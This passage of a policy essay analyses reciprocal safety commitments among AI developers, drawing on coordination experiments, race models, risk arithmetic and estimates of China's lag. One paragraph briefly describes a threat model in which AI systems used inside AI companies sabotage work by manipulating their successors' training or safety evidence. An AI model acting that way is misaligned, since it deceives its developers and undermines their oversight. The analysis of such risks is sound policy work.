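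We can't infer from these students what share of AI companies are free riders. The students were anonymous, couldn't identify who had let them down, and were shuffled after every round in the repeated game. Frontier developers know each other, expect to meet again and can explain themselves in public, all of which should make cooperation easier. But the students weren't competing, so a student who gave less than the others ended up richer without taking their customers. I expect the arithmetic of imperfect matching to apply to companies better than the percentages do.

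*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) added the competition. It paired up 338 people recruited online, who played companies developing a technology. Each round, a player chose safe development, which moved it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had often chosen unsafe development might lose everything. Players couldn't know exactly when the race would end.

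The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the estimates imply that the odds of an unsafe choice were 80 to 90% higher if the opponent had just played unsafe. This result is only suggestive, because both hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed and they found this pattern in a later exploratory analysis. They warn against reading it as cause and effect. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title about falling behind is weaker still, since the main estimate was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of their analysis.

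The formula leaves out a developer's position in the race, which could still matter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a mathematical model in which two firms choose how fast to develop. In one pattern of play, the firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If the two are level, both pause unless they have already gone too far past the safety threshold. Two developers with identical clauses might therefore behave differently if one is ahead.

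### The argument from price matching

The worked example may well be too pessimistic, because a promise to match can discourage the first move. When a shop promises to match any competitor's price, it can keep prices high at both shops. A competitor that cuts its price will gain few customers, because the shop will cut its own price too, so the competitor may never make the first cut. Similarly, if Alder and Birch promise to match each other's weakening, neither may ever weaken. Both would then stay at their targets, and the low levels in the table would describe only a threat that neither has to carry out.

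Datta and Offenberg (2006), in *An Experimental Examination of Competitor-Based Price Matching Guarantees*, tested the original version with pairs of sellers and ten computerised buyers, each willing to pay up to $10. When the product cost both sellers $5 to make, theory predicted a price of $5 without matching and $10 if both promised to match. Prices were significantly higher when sellers could make the promise.

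The effect was weaker when one seller had lower costs, because such a seller can earn more by undercutting its rival than by sharing the market. In the experiment, a seller with costs of $2 earns $40 by sharing the ten buyers at $10. If its rival's costs are $5, taking all the buyers by charging just under $5 would earn it only about $30, so it prefers to share. If its rival's costs are $8, it can charge just under $8 and earn about $60. The rival can't match that price without losing money, so the threat fails. A developer that is unusually well placed to profit from lower standards would be similarly hard to deter.

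Evidence from real markets is mixed. *Price-Matching Policies* (Hess and Gerstner, 1988) found that price matching helped supermarkets avoid price competition. *Measuring the competition effects of price-matching guarantees* (Mamadehussene) estimated that matching did more to soften competition than to sharpen it in the car tyre market. However, *Price Matching Guarantees and Collusion* (Cabral, Duerr and colleagues, 2021) cites other research in which a British supermarket's promise to beat rivals' prices led to lower prices.

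Cabral and colleagues studied Shell's petrol stations in Germany, which began matching prices for loyalty-card holders in May 2015. Within weeks, stations were raising their prices by about 3 cents around noon. How willing other stations were to copy the rise varied with their distance from the nearest Shell, as the theory predicted. They argue that a station that keeps its price low wins fewer customers when its rival matches, so it has less reason to keep it low. This suggests that a matching promise might help developers raise their standards as well as keep them. Alder could try an expensive safeguard, knowing it could drop the safeguard if Birch didn't follow, and Birch would gain less by refusing.

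Price-matching promises that allow a margin may also keep prices high. According to Cabral and colleagues, *Do Price-Matching Guarantees with Markups Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* (Pollak, 2017) argues that a promise to match a rival's price plus a markup has the same potential to do so as exact matching.

The analogy has a serious gap, though, because a price cut costs the shop money on every sale, whereas weakening a safeguard saves the developer money. The shop benefits only if the cut attracts customers, so once rivals match it, the cut is a pure loss. If Dogwood cuts its testing from 30 days to 10 and everyone matches, Dogwood gains no lead over its rivals but still saves 20 days of testing. The threat therefore works only if Dogwood expects lower standards across the industry to harm it more than the saved testing time benefits it, perhaps because an accident at any developer would bring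 harsh regulation or frighten away Dogwood's customers.

Matching also has to be quick and nearly universal. A shopper with a competitor's advertisement gets the lower price on the spot, but a developer that first has to confirm a rival's lapse rigorously may take months to respond, by which time the rival could have released its model and won customers. Datta and Offenberg mention earlier experiments in which price matching kept prices up only when buyers could claim the lower price without hassle. They also cite a theoretical result that the collusion requires every seller to adopt the policy. Elm hasn't adopted matching and will stay at 3.

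Drafters therefore face a trade-off when they set a floor. If Dogwood is considering going from 6 to 3 and its rivals have no floor, it has to expect them to follow it to 3. If their floor is 5, it can expect to compete at 3 against rivals at 5, which is much more attractive. The floor protects the public when a developer would weaken its safeguards anyway, but it also makes weakening more tempting for a developer that the threat of rivals matching the full drop might have stopped.

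## Judging whether the least careful developer sets the risk

A floor protects the public only if one developer's care still reduces the risk when another is careless. If Elm's safeguards alone determined the likelihood of a catastrophe, the other four developers could all lower theirs to 3 without making the world more dangerous. Anthropic's 2024 clause and OpenAI's 2025 clause rely on a similar assumption, because they let the company relax its safeguards when it thinks its own contribution to the danger would be small. The assumption holds for only some dangers from AI.

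### How separate efforts combine

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described three ways in which people's separate efforts can produce something that they all share.

- Under the sum rule, the total counts. If five towns pay to clean up a river, a pound from any of them helps equally.
- Under the weakest-link rule, only the lowest effort counts. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, retell Hirshleifer's story of Anarchia, a low-lying island where each citizen builds a dike on their own land. The island floods if the weakest dike breaks, so anyone who builds a stronger one wastes the extra work.
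- Under the best-shot rule, only the highest effort counts. If five laboratories look for a vaccine, one success is enough.

Many real cases fall somewhere in between. When a storm hits Anarchia's whole coast equally, only the weakest dike matters. But if each stretch of coast gets its own storms, and a breach anywhere floods the island, every dike matters, because any of them might face the worst storm. A citizen who lets a sound dike decay then makes a flood more likely, even if the neighbour's dike is already in a terrible state. This is therefore not a pure weakest-link problem, even though one failure ruins everyone.

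The rules also affect how tempting it is to rely on others, which is more tempting when somebody else can find the vaccine than when nobody can make up for your weak dike. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this.

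### Which rule fits which danger

For misuse, the least careful developer can come close to setting the risk. Suppose an attacker wants help with a biological weapon and all five developers' models could provide it. If Alder's model refuses, the attacker can try the others until Elm's agrees, so Alder's refusals protect nobody. This holds only if the attacker can find and access the least guarded model and that model is capable enough to help. If only Alder's model can help, Alder's safeguards decide the outcome. The argument depends on how far behind in capability the careless developers are, including Chinese companies and those that release open-weight models.

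Theft of weights works similarly. Government hackers who want a frontier model can pick the company that is easiest to break into, and if Elm has an equally good model, expensive security at Alder may only send them to Elm. But hackers who steal Alder's model can modify it and run it without Alder's restrictions, so even the most careful developer's model can end up with the fewest safeguards. Alder's security therefore matters most when its model is better than any other they could steal.

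Loss of control is more like the dikes with separate storms. Anthropic is concerned that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies could sabotage those companies' work, for example by manipulating the training of their successors or the evidence about safety. This could happen at any company with capable enough systems. Elm's carelessness doesn't make Alder's systems any safer, so Alder has as much reason to watch them as before. The risks wouldn't be fully independent, though, because the companies' systems might fail together if all five used the same flawed training method.

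Safety research can follow the best-shot rule. If Birch finds a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its developer, and publishes it, all five companies can use it. This gives each of them a reason to let someone else pay for the work. But the method won't help at Elm until Elm adopts it.

### The arithmetic of independent risks

Suppose that over some period Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and Elm has a 10% chance. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 minus the chance that all five avoid one:

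1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90) = 13.5%

The table compares this with full substitution, in which the danger comes entirely from misusers who always find the least guarded model.

| | Independent risks | Full substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Four developers at 1%, Elm at 10% | 13.5% | 10% |
| Alder weakens to 10% | 21.4% | 10% |
| All four weaken to 10% | 41.0% | 10% |
| Alder improves to 0.5% | 13.1% | 10% |
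| Elm improves to 1% | 4.9% | 1% |

If the developers' risks are independent, Elm contributes by far the most risk. Alder could lower the total only slightly by becoming even more careful, but becoming careless would add 7.9 percentage points. If the other three followed, the total would rise to roughly three times its original level.

Each percentage point of risk that Alder adds raises the total by one point multiplied by the chance that the other four avoid a catastrophe. That chance is about 87%, but it would fall to about 49% if Elm's own risk were 50%, and to about 10% if Elm's risk were 90%. A careless rival therefore makes Alder's care almost pointless only if the rival is almost certain to cause the catastrophe itself.

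Under full substitution, Alder's lapse doesn't change the risk as long as Elm is at 10%. A drafter who thinks each column is equally likely to be right should still expect the lapse to add about 3.9 percentage points, which is a large increase in the chance of a catastrophe.

A company can also make a lapse look less serious than it is by reporting the increase in risk relative to the existing total. If all five developers started at 1%, a rise in Alder's risk to 10% would nearly triple the total, from 4.9% to 13.5%. With Elm already at 10%, the same change raises the total by a little over half. In percentage points the two increases are almost the same, at 8.6 and 7.9. A clause that lets a developer lower its safeguards if this wouldn't "meaningfully" increase overall risk should therefore require the estimate in percentage points.

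### Raising the lowest level together

When the least careful developer sets the risk, all developers might prefer to take more care together. Experiments suggest that this becomes difficult with more than two or three participants, even if nobody gains by doing less than the rest.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had students choose an effort from 1 to 7 in each round, without talking to one another. The game paid each student, in dollars:

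0.60 + 0.20 × (*lowest effort in the group*) − 0.10 × (*own effort*)

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

In all seven groups of 14 to 16 students, the lowest effort was 1 in every round after the third. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that 72% of the students had dropped to 1 within ten rounds. When the same students played in fixed pairs, 90% reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. Effort showed no clear trend when the pairs changed every round, so keeping the same partner seems to have mattered as well as having only one.

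The students evidently understood the game. When van Huyck and colleagues made effort free, 84% chose 7 in the first round and 96% chose it by the fifth. When effort became costly again, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds.

The students' problem was that they doubted one another. As in the assurance game, a student choosing between 1 and 7 should pick 7 only if the chance that everyone else does is above one half. If each of the others is 95% likely to pick 7, that chance is 95% for a student with one partner but only 46% for a student with 15, who does better by picking 1. It is 81% for a student with four partners, the number each developer would have in an industry of five.

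Real groups of about that size do worse than this calculation suggests. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) compiles results from several studies of the same kind of game. By the fifth round, the lowest effort was 7 in 86% of pairs but only 18% of groups of three. In 80% of groups of six and every group of eight or more, it was 1.

Weber then tried to build a large group out of a small one. Two students played for several rounds, and others joined, usually one at a time, until there were 12. In nine of these groups, newcomers knew the lowest effort from every earlier round. Three of the nine kept the lowest effort at 7 as they grew to 12 members, which no group that started with 12 managed. Three others had fallen to 1 by the time they had 12 members, and the remaining three were in between. In three more groups, newcomers were not told about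 earlier rounds, and the lowest effort was 1 in all three by the time they had eight members.

This is encouraging but limited evidence for starting a safety pledge with two or three developers and letting later members see their record before joining. When Weber treated each group as a single observation, the differences were not statistically significant at the usual level. In a follow-up where student managers chose how fast their groups grew, all four expanded too quickly at first, and the lowest effort in their groups fell. Two started again more slowly and reached 12 members at efforts of 6 and 7.

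Setting a good example is less reliable. Cartwright and colleagues let one member of a group of four choose publicly before the others. Some groups did much better as a result, but most stayed at low effort, whether the leader volunteered or was picked at random. The researchers attribute the poor results mainly to the leaders rather than the followers.

Money worked better in *A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004), which studied groups of four "employees" whose effort had typically sunk to the lowest level while bonuses were small. The bonus depended on the lowest effort in the group. Raising it increased effort, and small raises worked as well as large ones. Once a group had recovered, cutting the bonus again reduced effort only slightly. Brandts and Cooper think the bonus worked mostly as a signal for everyone to raise their effort at the same time, although restarting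 the game didn't have this effect. A government that wanted developers to raise a shared standard might therefore achieve a lot with a modest, temporary reward, provided that every developer knew the others were getting it too.

People may also do better if they can choose their group. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let groups merge and members leave, in a version of the game where larger groups could earn more. In most of their experimental communities, large groups with high effort emerged. The large groups grew from small ones that seemed to set a norm of making full effort and not overreacting when it briefly dipped.

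Developers have an advantage over most of these students because they can talk to each other, publish their policies and explain a lapse. But the students had no reason to cut their effort if everyone else kept theirs up, while a developer would have a reason to weaken its safety commitments if being the only one to do so could win it customers.

### Races that only one team can win

In a race to build a powerful AI first, the winner's care may be the only care that matters. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race.

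Each of *n* teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and if it is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

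Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it has made a disaster more likely, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. Teams have no reason to change their safety further when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

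*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which makes it 80%. Halving the enmity, *e*, reduces the risk to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. Raising *μ*, which makes capability count for more, also reduces the risk because a team then gains less by skimping on safety.

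Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the example with two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and the risk depends on how close the second team is, because the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. A leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 at full enmity and 0.6 at half enmity.

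This doesn't count against developers telling one another about their safeguards, because the information in the model concerns capability. A drafter could ask for evidence of what a company's safeguards do without asking how far along its next AI system is, although the two can be hard to separate.

More teams usually make a race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

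The model also leaves out much that a drafter would want to know. All the teams have the same enmity and the same view of disaster, so the model has no team like Elm. Each team chooses its safety level once, and a losing team can't cause an accident. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the 2026 model of two firms, relaxes one of these assumptions by letting a leader stop and wait for safety research. The 2021 model of voluntary commitments adds penalties for broken promises. Either change gives a team an alternative to cutting safety to keep up. Because teams choose only once, the model also can't capture how players in the 2026 race experiment seemed to respond to a rival's latest move.

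### Would the weakest protections set the pace?

The race model offers some support for Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. If Alder stops near the finish and Elm is close behind, Elm wins, and only Elm's safety level matters.

If the risks are independent, whether a pause by Alder lowers the total risk depends on how dangerous Alder is. If Alder's risk is 1%, pausing reduces it to zero and lowers the total from 13.5% to 12.7%. That small gain would disappear if the pause raised Elm's risk from 10% to 10.9%, perhaps because Elm took Alder's customers and expanded faster, or because Alder could no longer produce safety research that Elm would have used. Anthropic's worry is quite plausible in this case.

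But Anthropic's old commitment called for a pause only when its safeguards were inadequate, and a developer in that position may be much more like Elm. If carrying on would put Alder's risk at 10%, a pause cuts the total risk from 21.4% to 12.7%, and Elm's risk would have to rise from 10% to 19% to cancel the benefit. The argument against pausing unilaterally is therefore weakest in the situation the commitment was meant for.

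A careful developer that stops training new models can still do safety research on the ones it has, though it may have less money for the work and may learn less about the newest dangers. If it keeps training new models to do research that protects everyone, it should be able to point to results its rivals have adopted.

Anthropic's plans don't treat every danger as a weakest-link problem. The company expects, but doesn't guarantee, that it will meet its industry-wide recommendations for misaligned AI systems even if other developers don't. That makes sense if loss of control is a separate risk at each company. It expects to do the same for models that could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, which makes most sense if at least some misusers wouldn't switch to a less guarded model. For models that could help develop new weapons, Anthropic promises less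 than it recommends for the industry. That gap is easiest to defend if thieves could get an equally capable model elsewhere, and hardest if Anthropic's model is the best available.

A drafter can make the same distinctions in a reciprocal clause. The clause might let Alder relax a restriction on what users can ask once an equally capable rival model answers the same questions freely, but it shouldn't let Alder monitor its own AI systems less just because Elm has stopped monitoring Elm's.

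## Choosing which rivals count

A reciprocal clause must also specify which companies' lapses release a developer from its promise. These companies are the clause's reference set. Under most downward clauses, adding a company to this set makes the promise bind less often, because one more rival might lapse.

Suppose Alder promises 30 days of outside testing as long as its three rivals do the same, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of complying in a given year. The chance that all three comply is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The table compares the requirement that every rival comply with two looser ones.

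| Alder's promise binds if | 3 rivals | 5 rivals | 10 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rivals comply | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| More than half comply | 97% | 99% | 99.8% |
| At least one complies | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With ten rivals, each would have to comply in about 99% of years for the "all rivals" test to bind Alder nine years in ten. The loosest test is almost an unconditional promise, since Alder would have to keep testing even if nine of the ten rivals stopped. Drafters should be careful with the word "any", because "if any rival complies" is the loosest test and "unless any rival lapses" is the strictest. Anthropic's 2024 clause and OpenAI's 2025 clause are close to the strictest, because one careless frontier developer is enough to trigger them.

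"Most of the market" could mean most companies or most sales. If Birch makes 60% of the rivals' sales, a test based on sales depends entirely on Birch, and the chance that Alder's promise binds is 90% no matter how many small rivals there are.

The table assumes that rivals lapse independently. If they tend to lapse together, perhaps because the political mood has changed, the commitment binds more often than the table shows under the strictest test and less often under the other two. A company that never complies makes a much bigger difference. If Elm is one of five rivals and always refuses, the chance that all comply is zero, but the chance that more than half do is still 95%.

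The effect of a larger set of rivals depends on the clause. Anthropic's two duties to delay depend on what all of its competitors are doing, so they apply less often as the set grows. Its duty to copy better safeguards applies more often, because only one competitor has to have something worth copying. A drafter could sensibly use a short list of rivals for duties that depend on all competitors and a long one for duties that any single competitor can trigger.

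### Four ways to draw the set

| Method | Who falls in | Who can slip out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named list | The companies on it | New companies and spin-offs | The drafters |
| Compute or revenue threshold | Developers with huge training runs or large sales | Efficient or low-earning developers | Drafters or legislators, relying on developers' figures |
| Capability test | Anyone whose model can do something dangerous | Developers that hide a model or test it badly | Whoever runs the test |
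| Time behind the leader | Anyone within, say, six months of the best model | Developers that are between releases | Whoever maintains the ranking |

Listing rivals by name is the clearest option, but the list soon goes out of date. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, most people had never heard of the Chinese company DeepSeek before January 2025, when it released a model that rivalled the best American ones. A list written a month earlier would probably have left DeepSeek out.

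Lawmakers have preferred to use thresholds. California's SB 53 covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and puts its heaviest duties on those that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses similar thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can add models below that threshold, and a developer can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk.

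These thresholds would leave out some capable rivals. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, OpenAI 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, Alibaba 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen3-Max, and DeepSeek 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, the model that surprised many people in January 2025. Only Grok 4 is above California's threshold, and R1 is below even Europe's. A developer whose model falls below a threshold may still be covered, since another of its models may have used more. Epoch calls the first three estimates speculative and gives no figure for Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Unless companies disclose their figures, a developer that applies a compute threshold to its rivals will often have to guess which ones meet it.

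A revenue threshold would miss many of the same companies. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

A capability test matches the danger most closely, because it would cover a small company's cheap model if that model could help somebody build a weapon. It is also the hardest test to apply to another company. METR and Anthropic had difficulty determining whether Anthropic's own models had crossed the automated-research threshold in July 2026, even with unpublished data, and a rival would have far less information.

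Anthropic says third parties should ideally decide which developers have to make a case for their systems' safety, while sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. A voluntary pledge won't have a third party to do this unless its drafters create one.

### Terms that a developer can stretch

Anthropic's Appendix A doesn't define "competitor", "will soon develop" or "significant lead". Suppose a developer called Alder adopts the appendix word for word and builds a highly capable model, while two other developers, Birch and Cedar, are four and eight months behind.

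If "soon" means three months, Alder is in the lead and must delay its work until it can make a strong argument for safety. If it means six months, Birch will soon have such a model too, and Alder must delay only if Birch can show that it has contained the risk. If it means a year, Cedar must show this as well. The longer the period Alder counts as "soon", the less likely it is to have to delay.

The definition of "significant lead" determines how long a delay can last. Alder's lead shrinks by a month for every month it waits while Birch carries on. If Alder considers three months significant, its duty to delay ends after about one month, but if it considers one month significant, it might have to wait for three.

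A developer could also change which companies it counts as competitors to suit the clause. Alder could include an obscure company with terrible safeguards if the clause depends on whether all competitors are careful, and exclude a small specialist with an excellent safeguard if it depends on whether any competitor has a better one.

Anthropic may not intend to read its terms this way. It says it would strongly consider pausing to improve safety even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. But a rival deciding whether to rely on the clause has to allow for the least generous reading. A drafter can prevent most of this ambiguity by using one definition of "competitor" throughout and replacing "soon" and "significant" with a specific number of months.

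People who argue for a bigger American lead over China are often just as vague. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None of them had a clear answer, and they seemed to assume that a larger lead is always better. A company that can keep asking for a larger lead may never have to slow down.

### How far behind the others are

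A lead stated in months is useful only if developers agree on how to measure it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in his November 2026 essay that the leading American companies seldom lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months. Researchers have tried to measure this gap more precisely.

Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models took seven months on average to match American scores on an index that combines many tests, with a range of four to 14 months. In a separate comparison, it found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts China six to seven months behind. Its author would add about two months, because American companies often use their best models internally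 for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes the institute's two methods. On 70 separate tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a Claude model from February. In simulated attacks on whole networks, the gap was about seven months, but the institute considers this weaker evidence because it ran fewer scenarios. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch's result for the newer GLM-5.3.

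Other methods give quite different answers. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, finds the date when a closed model first matched each new open-weight one. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that most open-weight models were two to six months behind at release, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was only 64 days behind. Because a developer's lag grows every day until its next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by December 3, 2026, when it was still the best open-weight model.

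In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3% behind its US rivals on the LiveBench test, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But in late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the leading American model scored 65 on another index and the leading Chinese one 47, and that the gap might grow to nine months. It is hard to tell from a percentage gap on one test how far behind a model is in time, since a few points could take a week or a year to make up. SPAR (2026), a research project, compared three measures in March and found that the gap varied nearly fivefold between them.

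These differences would change who is in the set. A rule that counted everyone within six months of the leader would include Moonshot by Raschka's method but exclude even the best Chinese developer by Epoch's average. A drafter who uses time behind the leader should therefore name the index and fix its version, as Raschka does, because the people who run these rankings revise them. Keeping a developer in the set for a year after it last qualified would also stop it from dropping out just before a big release.

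### Whether Chinese developers need to be in the set

The usual argument for including Chinese companies is that they would overtake American ones that slowed down. In a passage Qian quotes, Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

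However, today's lead may be a poor guide to how long American companies could safely wait. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that what matters is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. Some of China's progress comes from its own chips, researchers and data, but some depends on American work. An important example is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers.

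The ChinaTalk analysis tries to separate the effects of computing power and distillation, using estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation seems to recover about 6.5 of those months, leaving roughly the gap that Epoch measured. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have nothing newer to learn from in that time, so the gap might barely change. Limiting American companies' computing power would reduce the lead, but the author doubts it would eliminate it.

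The 6.5-month figure is the weakest part of this calculation. It rests on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1. The past may also be a poor guide, because American companies have been making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

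New American chip controls could have a similar effect. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate that China rents nearly a quarter of its AI computing power remotely and gets another fifth from smuggled chips. If both sources shrink, the American lead should grow. But more of China's remaining progress would then be homegrown, and that part wouldn't slow down just because American companies did.

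The effect on distillation also depends on American companies acting together. If Alder alone holds its model back for 30 days, Chinese developers can still distill Birch's. This gives Alder and Birch a good reason to make their promises reciprocal even if no Chinese company joins them.

How much of the lead a commitment would use depends on what it requires. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates this with a forecasting model:

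- Anthropic's decision to put off training its next model by six weeks would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.
- Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help with research on later ones. If developers kept this up throughout a period of very rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.
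- A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants Congress to require, would delay it by about two months.

These figures are very uncertain, but all of them are well below a lead of six or seven months, so American developers could probably make such commitments without China and still be ahead. Lifland himself wants to go much further. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, longer than any plausible lead, so an agreement with China would probably be necessary.

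A promise of 30 days' testing can therefore leave Chinese companies out of the rivals that count, but a promise to pause for years probably can't. Including them creates a large practical problem. Hindustan Times notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and other small Chinese companies lose money and have to keep releasing models to raise more, so a month's delay could be hard for them to accept. Under an "all rivals" test, a single Chinese company's refusal would release every company in California from its promise.

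A drafter could leave Chinese developers out of the ordinary test but add an exit for emergencies, perhaps if an independent tester finds that one of them is within two months of the leader. The limit would need to be set carefully, since by Raschka's method Kimi K3.1 Pro would have missed a 60-day limit by four days.

Another useful question for a developer that cites China is whether it would accept the commitment if China joined. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz similarly asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. If the answer is no, adding more companies won't produce agreement.

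### Open-weight models and companies that refuse

An open-weight developer can't keep some promises. It can train a model to refuse questions about weapons, but anyone who downloads the model can remove the refusals. The developer also can't recall the copies, which is why the AI Security Institute describes "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If Alder's promise to restrict its model required every rival to do the same, one capable open-weight release could permanently end the promise, and most Chinese companies release their best models with open weights.

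For these restrictions, it makes more sense for a clause to refer to a model than to a developer. Alder could relax one restriction, while keeping its other safeguards, once people can download an equally capable model without that restriction. It should have to wait for the release rather than act in anticipation of it. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, waiting gives people who defend computer systems those months to prepare.

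A promise should usually not depend on a company like Elm that refuses every pledge. If it depends on all five rivals, including Elm, it never binds, but if it depends only on the other four and each is 90% reliable, it binds 66% of the time. Amodei argues that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). That is a strong argument for a law that covers Elm, but it doesn't justify releasing the other companies from their promises, because their care can still prevent accidents at their own companies.

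A reluctant company that signs may cause more trouble than one that refuses. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game if they wanted to, and he says the same of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If Elm signed and filed an empty report, Alder would have to treat Elm as compliant or accuse it of cheating. The clause should therefore define compliance by what outside testers find at Elm, not by what Elm publishes.

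## Setting a joining threshold with assurance contracts

After a drafter has decided which rivals count, each of them may still wait for the others to sign. A joining threshold removes one reason to wait by setting the number of developers that must sign before a pledge binds any of them. Alder could sign a pledge of 30 days' outside testing knowing that it will be bound only if Birch, Cedar and Dogwood sign too. Economists call this kind of pledge an assurance contract.

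*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains the idea with a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a river. A resident has two reasons not to help build it. If too few people turn up, the work is wasted, and if enough do, the dike will also protect people who stayed at home. The mayor can remove the worry about wasted work by promising to start only if there are enough workers. Promising to start only if everybody comes also removes the temptation to stay at home. Everyone helping is then an equilibrium, meaning no one can gain by changing only their own choice.

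Tabarrok credits Amartya Sen with drawing attention to the two separate problems in 1967, and names Brubaker (1975) as an early advocate of assurance contracts. Palfrey and Rosenthal analysed the contracts formally in 1984, and Bagnoli and Lipman extended the analysis to contributions of any size in 1989. Many crowdfunding websites now use this kind of contract and return everyone's money if a campaign misses its target.

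An assurance contract has a serious weakness, because everybody staying at home is also an equilibrium. If I expect you to stay at home, I have no reason to walk to the town hall, and then you have no reason to either. Tabarrok counts over 33 million equilibria for a town of 25 people, and the town builds the dike in only one of them.

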